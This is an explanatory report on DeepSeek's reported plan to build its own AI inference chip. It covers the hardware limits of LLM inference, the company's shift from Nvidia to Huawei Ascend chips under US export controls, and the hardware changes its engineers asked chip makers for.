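# DeepSeek's plan to design its own AI inference chip

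## Training, inference and the chips they run on

On 7 July 2026, Reuters cited three unnamed people as saying that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek is designing its own chip (*Exclusive-China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say*, 2026). They said the chip is for inference, meaning it would run trained models for users rather than train new ones.

DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou, China, founded by Liang Wenfeng. It builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and releases them openly so that others can download them and run them on their own machines. Its reasoning model R1 set off a fall in US technology stocks in January 2025 because it performed well at low cost. In April 2026 the company previewed a newer model, V4, which it had adapted for chips from the Chinese company Huawei, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*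 (2026). DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*.

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training computes those weights from data. A developer does this once per model, on a large cluster of chips that may run for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished weights, which stay fixed, to respond to each request. Unlike the cost of training, which ends when the model is finished, the cost of inference grows with the number of users and answers. Ma and Patterson (2026) say in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the cost of inference determines whether a model is economically viable.

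Most companies use GPUs, general-purpose parallel processors such as Nvidia's H100, for both training and inference. But the two jobs place different demands on a chip, and the case for a separate inference chip is based on that difference.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in a document of 1,000 tokens and asks for a summary. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about a short word or part of one.)

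The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to all 1,000 tokens before fetching the next block. Because the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each fetch, prefill is limited by how fast the chip can multiply, as training is. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

The second stage is decode, in which the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch the weights again, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second, limits the speed.

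Engineers quantify this with the roofline model, which caps a chip's speed at either its peak rate of arithmetic or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs per byte fetched, whichever is lower. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second, using 16-bit numbers, and 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second of bandwidth. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 295, the number of operations per byte the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. When decoding for one user, the chip performs about one operation per byte, since a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and the chip does two operations with it. When processing the 1,000-token prompt, it performs around 1,000.

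That calculation is simplified, but more detailed studies support the same conclusion. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, moves roughly 100 times more bytes per operation in decode than in prefill. In *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) simulated an H100 with reduced resources. Prefill took only 17% longer with 40% less memory bandwidth, and decode took only 22% longer with half the computing capacity. Because both cuts still slowed the chip, "compute-bound" and "memory-bound" describe the main limit in each stage, not the only one.

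Decode has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. To produce a new token, the model compares it with all the earlier tokens, using two lists of numbers for each of them, a "key" and a "value". The cache stores these lists because recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of work. Prefill fills the cache, and decode adds to it with each token.

The size of the cache in bytes is two (one key and one value) times the number of layers in the model, the number of key-value sets per layer, the length of each key or value, the bytes per number, and the number of tokens so far. Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 gigabytes (GB) for one user of Meta's Llama 3 70B model with about 4,000 tokens of text, and 42.9 GB with 128,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 140 GB, so the cache for a single user with very long documents can need almost a third as much memory as the weights, and the chip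 rereads that cache at every step.

An operator can run prefill on one group of chips, send the KV cache across the network, and run decode on another group. DeepSeek does this in its own service, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by its engineers and Liang.

### Mixture of experts and the bandwidth ceiling

DeepSeek's models use a design called mixture of experts, in which part of each layer is divided into many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers have 256 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

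Using only some of the experts for each token saves arithmetic and, for a single user, memory traffic. It doesn't save memory space, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per weight, V3 occupies 671 GB, about three and a half times the memory of an Nvidia B200, so the operator must spread it over several chips and pass tokens between them over links called the interconnect.

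Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate tokens. V3 uses 37 billion active weights for each token, which take up 37 GB in FP8, a number format that stores each weight in one byte (8 bits). If a hypothetical chip's memory delivers 4 TB, or 4,000 GB, per second, it can read those weights about 108 times per second (4,000 divided by 37). A single user therefore cannot get more than about 108 tokens per second, however fast the chip multiplies.

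The same division gives a ceiling of about 90 tokens per second at the H100's bandwidth and about 216 at the B200's 8 TB per second. Halving the bytes read per token raises the ceiling as much as doubling the bandwidth. In FP4, a less precise 4-bit format, the model would read 18.5 GB per token, so the original 4 TB per second would also allow about 216 tokens per second.

Real systems can be slower or faster than the calculated speed. Reading the KV cache and waiting for other chips slow them down. Splitting the model across several chips speeds them up, because the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time. Speculative decoding, a software method, can also increase speed. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

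Bandwidth on this scale comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Ma and Patterson list one stack of a recent type at 1,638 GB per second, compared with 51 GB per second for a module of ordinary server memory. HBM is also expensive, and they estimate its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025 while ordinary memory got cheaper.

### Sharing the weights among many users

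Commercial services process requests from many users together, which is called batching. If a chip decodes for 16 users at once, it can fetch each block of weights once and use it for all 16. With a dense model, this cuts the weight data fetched per user to a sixteenth, with almost no loss of speed until the arithmetic units are fully occupied. Batching is the main reason chatbots are affordable.

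Two things limit the benefit of batching. Each user has a separate KV cache, which the chip must store and read for that user alone. And in a mixture of experts, the tokens in a batch mostly go to different experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected number of experts that a batch needs as N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^B), if the router spreads tokens evenly. Here N is the number of experts in the layer, k is the number per token and B is the number of tokens in the batch. For a Qwen3 model with 128 experts and eight per token, a batch of 16 tokens from 16 users needs about 82 experts, roughly ten times as many as a single user's token needs.

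Putting V3's numbers into the formula (256 experts, eight per token, ignoring the shared one) gives the following.

| Users decoding together | Experts fetched per layer | Expert weights fetched per user, relative to one user alone | The same for a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 102 | 80% | 6% |
| 64 | 222 | 43% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.4% |

Sharing helps once the batch is so large that the chip is fetching every expert anyway, but that takes hundreds of simultaneous users. Actual routers don't spread tokens perfectly evenly across experts, and *XShare* (2026) reports that 62% of experts were in use at a batch of 32 and 95% at a batch of 64.

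Decode time appears to depend closely on how many experts the system fetches. *BASE* (2026) varied how many it could fetch per step, from four to 32, and found that decode time rose almost linearly on all three model designs tested. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime*. Operators often keep spare copies of popular experts on other GPUs to even out the number of tokens each GPU handles, but in one of the paper's tests this increased the experts fetched per batch by nearly 30% and made decode 14% slower. The paper also calculated that even 1,024 tokens decoding together would be too few to keep the arithmetic units of an H100 or a B200 fully busy when running V3.

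A very large service can partly avoid this by giving each chip only a few experts and sending it tokens from thousands of users. The traffic then moves to the interconnect, which Zhao and colleagues regard as setting the upper limit on how fast such a model can run. A good inference chip for DeepSeek's kind of model therefore needs fast memory and fast links, but probably needs less arithmetic capacity than a top GPU has.

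### What a custom chip can leave out

A GPU is built for many kinds of work. Its matrix units do most of the arithmetic in a language model, but it also has wide vector units for other calculations, large caches, and circuits for high-precision arithmetic, which scientific computing needs but chatbots don't. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) argues that vendors build mainstream GPUs for the most demanding job, training very large models, and that companies then use them for inference, often less cost-effectively. Meta has an interest in this argument because it designs its own chips, but the simulations by Zhang and colleagues support it.

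A custom inference chip, or inference ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is a chip for running a known family of models. Zhang and colleagues modeled a possible design for decode, starting from the H100. They kept all of its memory bandwidth, halved the matrix units in each core, cut the vector units to a quarter, and shrank the caches. The resulting chip was 36% smaller, with 28% lower rated power. In simulation, it kept 97% of the H100's decode speed but only 69% of its prefill speed.

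The cost savings were much smaller. By their estimate, simplifying the decode processor cut its cost from $315 to $187, but both chips needed $720 worth of HBM, the most expensive part, so the total hardware cost fell by only 12%. (These are manufacturing costs without packaging or design, and they assume a modern Taiwanese production process.) Their prefill chip was 52% cheaper than the H100 because prefill can use a cheaper type of memory.

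OpenAI has taken this route with Jalapeño, a chip it developed with the American chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a blank-slate design for language-model inference that moves less data. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, each part of the chip works mainly with its own slice of HBM, which keeps weights and KV cache close to where the arithmetic happens. TechInsights considers immature software the weak point and expects OpenAI to keep using Nvidia's chips for training.

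Software is a large part of what a buyer gets with a GPU. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has libraries developed over many years, and a rival chip without them can lose much of the advantage suggested by its specifications. Patel and Singh cite independent tests in which AMD's MI300X, a GPU with a higher rated speed than Nvidia's H100, reached less than half its rated speed and was slower than the H100.

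A custom chip also leaves less room to change course. A designer's work ends with tape-out, when the finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. After tape-out, any correction to the circuits requires another round of manufacturing. OpenAI took nine months to get from first design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for a chip of this class. Meta says that hardware often reaches production two years after the forecasts its designers relied on, by which time the models may have changed.

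Over a few generations of models, developers changed how models store keys and values, which shrank the KV cache by roughly a factor of ten, by Patel and Singh's estimate. A chip with memory sized for the old cache would have had a lot of expensive HBM that the new models didn't need. A chip that lacks circuits for a new kind of calculation is worse off, because it may have to run that step slowly on whatever general-purpose units it has. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their two chips enough spare capacity to do the other's job, and in their simulations the system still cost 11% to 43% less than GPUs after the models or the workload had changed. Meta deals with such changes by planning a new chip about every six months and reusing most of the parts.

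DeepSeek would have one advantage over an outside chip vendor, because it decides what its next models will look like and can tell its chip designers early. Having its own chip would also constrain its researchers, who would have reason to avoid model designs that ran badly on it.

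## DeepSeek's move from Nvidia to Huawei chips, 2021 to June 2026

DeepSeek started with chips that its parent company, High-Flyer Capital Management, had already bought. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded in 2015, uses AI models to decide its trades and runs its own data centers. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, then the world's most advanced AI chip, and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centers, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many A100s.

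Few people around Liang saw the point of his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster. One business partner recalled that Liang couldn't explain it beyond "I want to build this, and it will be a game change", Fortune (2025) reported. But when Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, its researchers could use High-Flyer's A100 chips from the first day. DeepSeek could no longer have bought those chips itself, because the US had banned their sale to China in October 2022.

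### The H800 and its slower links

The ban was part of the US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips, memory and chip-making tools to China. The first version, of 7 October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both total processing power and the speed of links to other chips, so a chip that exceeded just one limit could still be sold legally. According to CSIS's government sources, US officials assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design such a chip.

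Nvidia needed far less time. Its chips contain small electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow the chip's links without reducing its processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the newer H100, took some minor redesign. Nvidia cut the H800's bandwidth between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 GB per second, according to Zhao and colleagues. It also cut 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for language models.

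Officials understood by December 2022 that the rules were not working as intended, but they did not change the limits and stop sales of both chips until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year between, although that includes some chips not meant for AI.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The company counted 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days with all the chips running. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to the $5.6 million that newspapers often quoted as the model's cost. The figure excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run, and because it is a rental estimate, it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent on hardware.

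The engineers designed V3 around the slow links. Each server holds eight GPUs. In practice, an H800 could send about 160 GB per second to other GPUs in its server, but only about 40 GB per second to another server. V3 sends each token to eight experts, and if those experts were in eight different servers, the token would have to cross the slower network eight times. So the engineers put 32 of the 256 experts on each of eight servers and limited the router to four servers per token. A token then crosses the network no more than four times, and the links inside each server carry it to any other experts there. DeepSeek dropped this limit in V4. The engineers also avoided tensor parallelism during training, a common method that splits each calculation among several GPUs and works badly when the links between them are slow.

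These choices are some of the best evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, pointed out that many of them make most sense for a team short of interconnect bandwidth. They don't show that DeepSeek had no other chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek held 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s (a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market) and 10,000 A100s. That estimate remains disputed. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it had.

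DeepSeek also relied on Nvidia for engineering help. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, cited records obtained by the committee in writing that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek get more out of the H800, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar wanted tighter controls and chose what to quote. Still, chip makers commonly work closely with leading model developers, and DeepSeek would later have to find such help elsewhere.

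Good engineering could make up for slow links, but not for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's network design had room for 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

Liang had made the same complaint in July 2024, in an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Asked about raising money, Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also estimated that Chinese developers might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. CSIS attributes a similar gap to using H800s instead of H100s, but in the translation Liang attributes half of the gap to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data.

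Liang also said that Nvidia's chips contain no secrets in theory, but that replacing them would take time because it means building a team from scratch and catching up with the next generation. Chinese chip projects often struggled because they had no developer community and got their information second-hand. Two years later, Reuters' sources said DeepSeek was working on its own AI inference chip.

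### The attempt to train on Ascend in 2025

Within a week of R1's release in January 2025, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store. The company soon had outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it far more likely that the company didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. If so, inference had become a bottleneck for a company that had bought its hardware mainly for research.

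Three people told the Financial Times that after R1 came out, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. According to their account, published in August 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend but met "persistent technical issues" (quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). Huawei sent engineers to work on site, but DeepSeek still never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The trouble delayed R2, which DeepSeek had planned to launch in May.

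Nobody has published a technical account of what went wrong. Industry sources told the newspaper that Chinese chips in general were behind Nvidia's in stability, links between chips, and software, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Those weaknesses would explain why inference worked when training didn't. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, so one failed chip or slow link can hold up all of them. Inference uses a smaller group of chips for each request, and if a group fails, the operator can restart it and send the request to another. Training also needs software for calculations that inference doesn't require, such as working out how to adjust each weight.

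SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) dates the official pressure to after April 2025, when the US temporarily stopped sales of the H20. That would have left DeepSeek only weeks before its planned launch, so the earlier date seems more plausible. Berkeley AI researcher Ritwik Gupta told the Financial Times that Huawei's trouble was due to "growing pains", and he expected a developer to eventually train a leading model on Huawei's chips.

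A week after that report, DeepSeek released V3.1. Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, described the update as optimized for Chinese chips. DeepSeek had trained it with a variant of the FP8 number format, and said on WeChat that it had chosen this variant for a coming generation of domestic chips. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had no built-in support for FP8. DeepSeek had earlier fitted a model to the H800, a finished chip, but it was now preparing its models for hardware that customers couldn't buy yet. This suggests that it knew something about the chip makers' plans.

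### V4 goes to Huawei first

Developers usually give chip makers an early copy of an important model so that their engineers can make it run well by launch. DeepSeek had done this with Nvidia before. Two people told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a head start of several weeks on V4, but had given no early access to the American chip makers Nvidia and AMD (*DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*). Reuters couldn't establish why. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China, and expected it to do Nvidia little harm.

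The same week, however, a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, and probably kept them in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). US rules bar Blackwell sales to China. The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips and might claim to have used Huawei's. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

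DeepSeek released the V4 preview in two versions on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token, and the cheaper V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Within hours, Huawei announced that all its Ascend "supernodes", large groups of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, could run both. Its engineers said on a livestream that the two companies' work before the release had significantly improved inference, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

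Huawei also said that V4's training made some use of its chips, according to Baptista, Wang and Pan (2026) in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters, limits this to part of the training of V4-Flash. Analysts at the Chinese broker Soochow Securities likewise wrote that DeepSeek used Ascend chips in training Flash, but was still adapting Pro for training on Chinese chips.

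If Huawei's statement is true, Ascend had made progress since the failure of 2025. It is hard to judge how much, because "part" could mean most of the main run or a short stage near the end, and Flash is less than a fifth the size of the larger model. The American official's claim could also be true, since DeepSeek could have used Blackwell chips for one part of the work and Ascend for another. Both sides had reasons to present their accounts as they did, since Huawei was selling chips and Washington was debating whether to sell more chips to China.

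*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's engineers tested one of their main speed improvements on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The method transfers tokens between chips while the experts are calculating, and it made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong versions without it. The code they released for it uses Nvidia's CUDA. They also checked that other low-level code gave results identical to those of hand-written CUDA programs. They evidently still used Nvidia's tools in their daily work while adapting V4 for Huawei.

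Holding V4 back didn't keep it off Nvidia's chips for long either. Anyone could download the weights, and Nvidia lists instructions, available on the day of release, for running V4 on its two latest chip generations. The head start gave Huawei a better launch on its own hardware and a lot of publicity.

### Orders surge and computing power runs short

The Chinese internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new Ascend 950PR chips before V4 appeared, five people told The Information, an American technology news site. The companies wanted to sell V4 through their cloud services and use it in their own products. The chip's price rose 20% within weeks.

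Reuters reported on 29 April, citing three people, that the same three companies approached Huawei about further orders after the release, as did firms that rent out computing power. V4 was one of several reasons for the demand. Customers had received samples of the 950PR in January, and their tests had gone well enough that ByteDance and Alibaba were planning orders by March. Nvidia's more powerful H200 was also not reaching China, because the US and Chinese governments disagreed about the terms of sale.

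Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, with full-scale shipments starting only in the second half of the year. Reuters expected output to fall short of demand, since export controls keep the best chip-making equipment out of China. Just the orders placed before V4's launch would have taken up a substantial part of that supply.

DeepSeek was short of chips too. When it launched V4, it told customers that Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", The Daily Star reported. The same constraints limited how much of the Pro service it could offer. DeepSeek expected to cut Pro's price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes became available in large numbers in the second half of 2026.

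The prices are consistent with scarcity. A million output tokens cost $3.48 on Pro and $0.28 on Flash, according to Fortune (2026). Pro cost about 12 times as much but uses only 3.8 times as many weights per token. The comparison is rough, because Pro also needs more memory and more chips, but a gap this wide suggests that DeepSeek was charging extra to limit demand for a service it couldn't expand.

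DeepSeek then cut the price much earlier than it had said it would. It had launched Pro with a temporary 75% discount, and on 23 May it made the discount permanent (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*, 2026). This left Pro at about three times Flash's launch price, close to the ratio of the weights the two models use. The cut is weak evidence that the chip shortage had ended. DeepSeek didn't say whether more Ascend chips had arrived, and Huawei's full-scale shipments were still to come, so competition from other Chinese models may have mattered more.

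### Whether Huawei has replaced Nvidia

By June 2026 DeepSeek depended on Huawei for inference, but there was little sign that it could train its models without Nvidia. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the consultancy Omdia, called V4 proof that top Chinese models "can now run on Chinese hardware". That is true of inference. But V3 and R1 were trained on Nvidia chips, and the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek also used Nvidia chips for training after its attempt on Ascend failed. Huawei itself claimed only a share of V4's training. If the American official was right about the Blackwell chips, DeepSeek's best model depended on hardware that the company could not legally replace.

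Washington could stop Nvidia's sales to China overnight, and did so more than once. It can't stop Huawei from selling chips inside China, but it can limit how many Huawei gets made by restricting the equipment used to make them. DeepSeek also has to compete for those chips with much larger companies. Because DeepSeek gives its models away, some of these companies want the chips to sell DeepSeek's own model, and each successful release increases demand for the chips DeepSeek needs. Alibaba's cloud service offered V4 on the day of release at the same prices as DeepSeek.

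On the other hand, DeepSeek has more influence over Huawei than it ever had over Nvidia. Losing DeepSeek as a customer would barely affect Nvidia's revenue, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, worried about losing Chinese developers and said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. Huawei had struggled for years to win large orders from Chinese technology companies, and V4 helped bring them in, so Huawei has good reason to listen to what DeepSeek wants from a chip.

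That influence doesn't produce more chips, however. Designing its own chip could free DeepSeek from waiting for Huawei's products, but if a Chinese foundry made the chip, DeepSeek would still need a share of the same scarce manufacturing capacity.

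## What DeepSeek asked chip makers to build, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek has not published a specification for its chip. The best public evidence of what the chip might contain comes from two papers in which the company's engineers told hardware makers what they wanted. Zhao and colleagues presented the first in June 2025 at ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference. They described problems they had encountered on Nvidia's H800 and suggested changes to future hardware. *DeepSeek-V4*, released with the V4 preview in April 2026, added four proposals for chip vendors.

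Neither paper mentions a chip designed by DeepSeek, and no source links the papers' requests to the design that Reuters' sources described. DeepSeek's engineers may have been writing mainly for Nvidia, Huawei and other suppliers. But they know what slows their models down, so anyone designing a chip for those models would have good reason to consult them.

### Memory and number formats

The engineers had already solved part of their memory problem through the model's design. An ordinary model stores keys and values for several attention "heads", parts of a layer that each detect a different kind of connection between tokens. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one shorter list and stores only that list. Each token adds 70 KB to V3's KV cache, compared with 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. A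 text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 9 GB in V3's cache and 66 GB in the LLaMA model's.

DeepSeek still wanted faster memory. It estimated that the memory language models need grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory such as HBM grows by less than 50%. It suggested stacking memory directly on top of the processor instead of beside it, which would give very high bandwidth, although the height of the stack would limit capacity. It thought this would be especially useful for very fast inference with mixture-of-experts models.

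DeepSeek also asked for changes to how chips do arithmetic. It trained V3 largely in FP8, which no developer of a large open model had done before, and the H800 made this harder than necessary. A chip's matrix unit multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total. On the H800, this total keeps only 13 binary digits after the leading one. A total of 16,384 can change only in steps of 2, so adding 1 to it has no effect. A 32-bit total keeps 23 digits and doesn't lose an added 1 until it reaches about 16.8 million. Over long sums, the lost amounts can make training unstable. The engineers asked for 32-bit totals, or for a setting that lets users choose the precision, because training and inference have different needs.

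The H800 also handles scaling factors badly. The usual version of FP8 can't hold a number larger than 448, so software divides a group of numbers by a shared factor before storing them and multiplies by it afterwards. V3 uses one factor for every 128 activations (the intermediate values that pass through the model) and one for every block of 128 by 128 weights. The H800's matrix units can't apply these factors, so the chip has to move partial results to its general-purpose units and multiply them there, which takes extra time. Zhao and colleagues wanted matrix units that take in the factors and finish the whole sum themselves. They noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already supported a similar method, but DeepSeek couldn't legally buy those.

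One of their ideas, a number format called LogFMT, failed because of the hardware. Experts send their results back to the other chips in a 16-bit format because lower precision reduces accuracy, and the engineers invented LogFMT to shrink this traffic. For each group of 128 numbers, software takes the logarithms of their absolute values and divides the range between the smallest and largest logarithms into equal steps. It then stores each number as a sign and a step count.

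Equal steps between logarithms mean equal percentage steps between the numbers. If the values in a group range from 0.01 to 100, 8-bit LogFMT covers them in 126 steps, each to a number about 7.6% larger than the last. FP8's steps vary between about 7% and 12.5% over most of its range. In tests on models with around 7 billion weights, 8-bit LogFMT gave better training accuracy than either standard version of FP8, and a 10-bit version did about as well as a 16-bit format.

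But the GPU was slow at calculating logarithms and exponentials. Combining the conversion with the data transfer added 50% to 100% overhead, and the engineers dropped the format. They asked for circuits in the chip or the network hardware to compress and decompress such formats. Sending results back at one byte per number instead of two would cut traffic between experts by a third, because the data sent out already uses one byte per number.

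### The speed limit set by the network

A calculation in the ISCA paper shows how much this traffic matters for inference. It gives the highest speed at which V3 could generate text for one user, assuming each chip holds a single expert and handles 32 tokens at a time.

In every layer, the system sends each token to nine experts, counting the shared one, and then collects nine results. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers at this point. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, so the traffic for 32 tokens is:

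3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers = about 6.05 million bytes

A network card of the type DeepSeek used carries 50 GB per second, so the round trip takes 120.96 microseconds.

To keep the chips busy, DeepSeek splits the requests into two batches and computes one while the other's data is in transit. In the best case, computing takes no longer than the transfer, so the network is always in use and each layer takes 241.92 microseconds, the time for one round trip per batch. V3's 61 layers then take 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits output to 67 tokens per second even if the chips calculate faster.

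The engineers then redid the calculation, replacing the network card with the links in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs that can each send 900 GB per second to the others. The round trip falls to 6.72 microseconds and the time per token to 0.82 milliseconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second. They call this figure purely theoretical, and with long texts the attention calculation would still take up much of the time.

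Memory could also limit speed. V3's 671 billion weights, divided among 257 experts in each of 61 layers, come to roughly 43 million per expert, or 43 MB in FP8. An H100 would need about 13 microseconds to read that from memory, twice as long as the round trip at 900 GB per second. The links would still be the limit only if memory were as fast as the B200's. Network delay, the time before the first byte arrives, also matters at such speeds. DeepSeek measured 3.33 microseconds for a tiny message over Nvidia's links inside a server. If every trip had that delay, waiting would take as long as sending the data.

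V3 can exceed the limit with its own form of speculative decoding, in which a small extra layer predicts the token after next. The prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time, and DeepSeek says this makes generation 1.8 times as fast. Applied to the network limit of 67 tokens per second, that speedup would give about 120.

### The 20 processor blocks

The paper's best-known complaint is that GPUs have to spend some of their processing capacity on communication. An H800 has 132 processor blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek used up to 20 of them for communication while training V3. These blocks forwarded data between the links inside a server and the network outside, copied it between memory buffers, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. Zhao and colleagues asked for a separate communication processor to take over these tasks, and for hardware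 that treats the two kinds of link as one network. They mentioned Huawei's Unified Bus as a new approach to combining the links.

The 20 processor blocks were unavailable for calculation during training, but they weren't idle. When serving users, DeepSeek has the network cards move data directly between the memories of different GPUs, which leaves the blocks free to calculate. Some accounts of DeepSeek's chip project nevertheless cite the 20 blocks as a reason to build an inference chip. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), for example, describes about a sixth of the H800's computing power as idling and presents this as an early step towards DeepSeek's own design.

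A communication processor would therefore help an inference chip less than the figure suggests. It could still be useful, because inference also requires adding up the experts' results.

A different traffic problem does affect inference. Operators can keep part of the KV cache in the cheaper memory attached to a server's ordinary processor, the CPU, and move it to the GPU when a user returns. These transfers can stall responses by filling the connection between CPU and GPU, which the network card also uses. The engineers asked for a way to prioritize urgent traffic, network circuits in the same package as the chip, and a much faster connection to the CPU.

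### UE8M0, the scaling format of August 2025

Two months after the ISCA paper, DeepSeek released V3.1. In its description of the model, the company wrote that it had used a little-known number format, the "UE8M0 FP8 scale data format", for both weights and activations. It had chosen this format with upcoming Chinese chips in mind.

UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factor shared by a group of FP8 numbers. The name means unsigned, with eight bits for the exponent and none for the mantissa, the part of a number that holds its digits. Because the format stores only an exponent, the scaling factor must be a power of two.

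Suppose the largest number in a group is 1,000. FP8 can store numbers only up to 448, and 1,000 divided by 448 is about 2.23. The next power of two is 4, so the software divides every number in the group by 4 and stores the exponent 2 (4 = 2²). A 30 in the same group becomes 7.5, which FP8 can store exactly. The 1,000 becomes 250, which FP8 rounds to 256 because it can store only multiples of 16 in that range. Multiplying by 4 again turns the 7.5 back into 30 and the 256 into 1,024.

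A factor of 2.23 would have preserved the 1,000, but the chip would have needed a full multiplication to apply it. To multiply by 4, the chip only has to add 2 to each number's exponent, which takes much simpler circuits. This simpler scaling helps chips without FP8 matrix units. According to Wallstreetcn's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* (2025), most Chinese AI chips at the time calculated with 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers. Such a chip can store the weights in FP8, which halves the data it reads from memory, and convert them to 16 bits with little computation just before multiplying.

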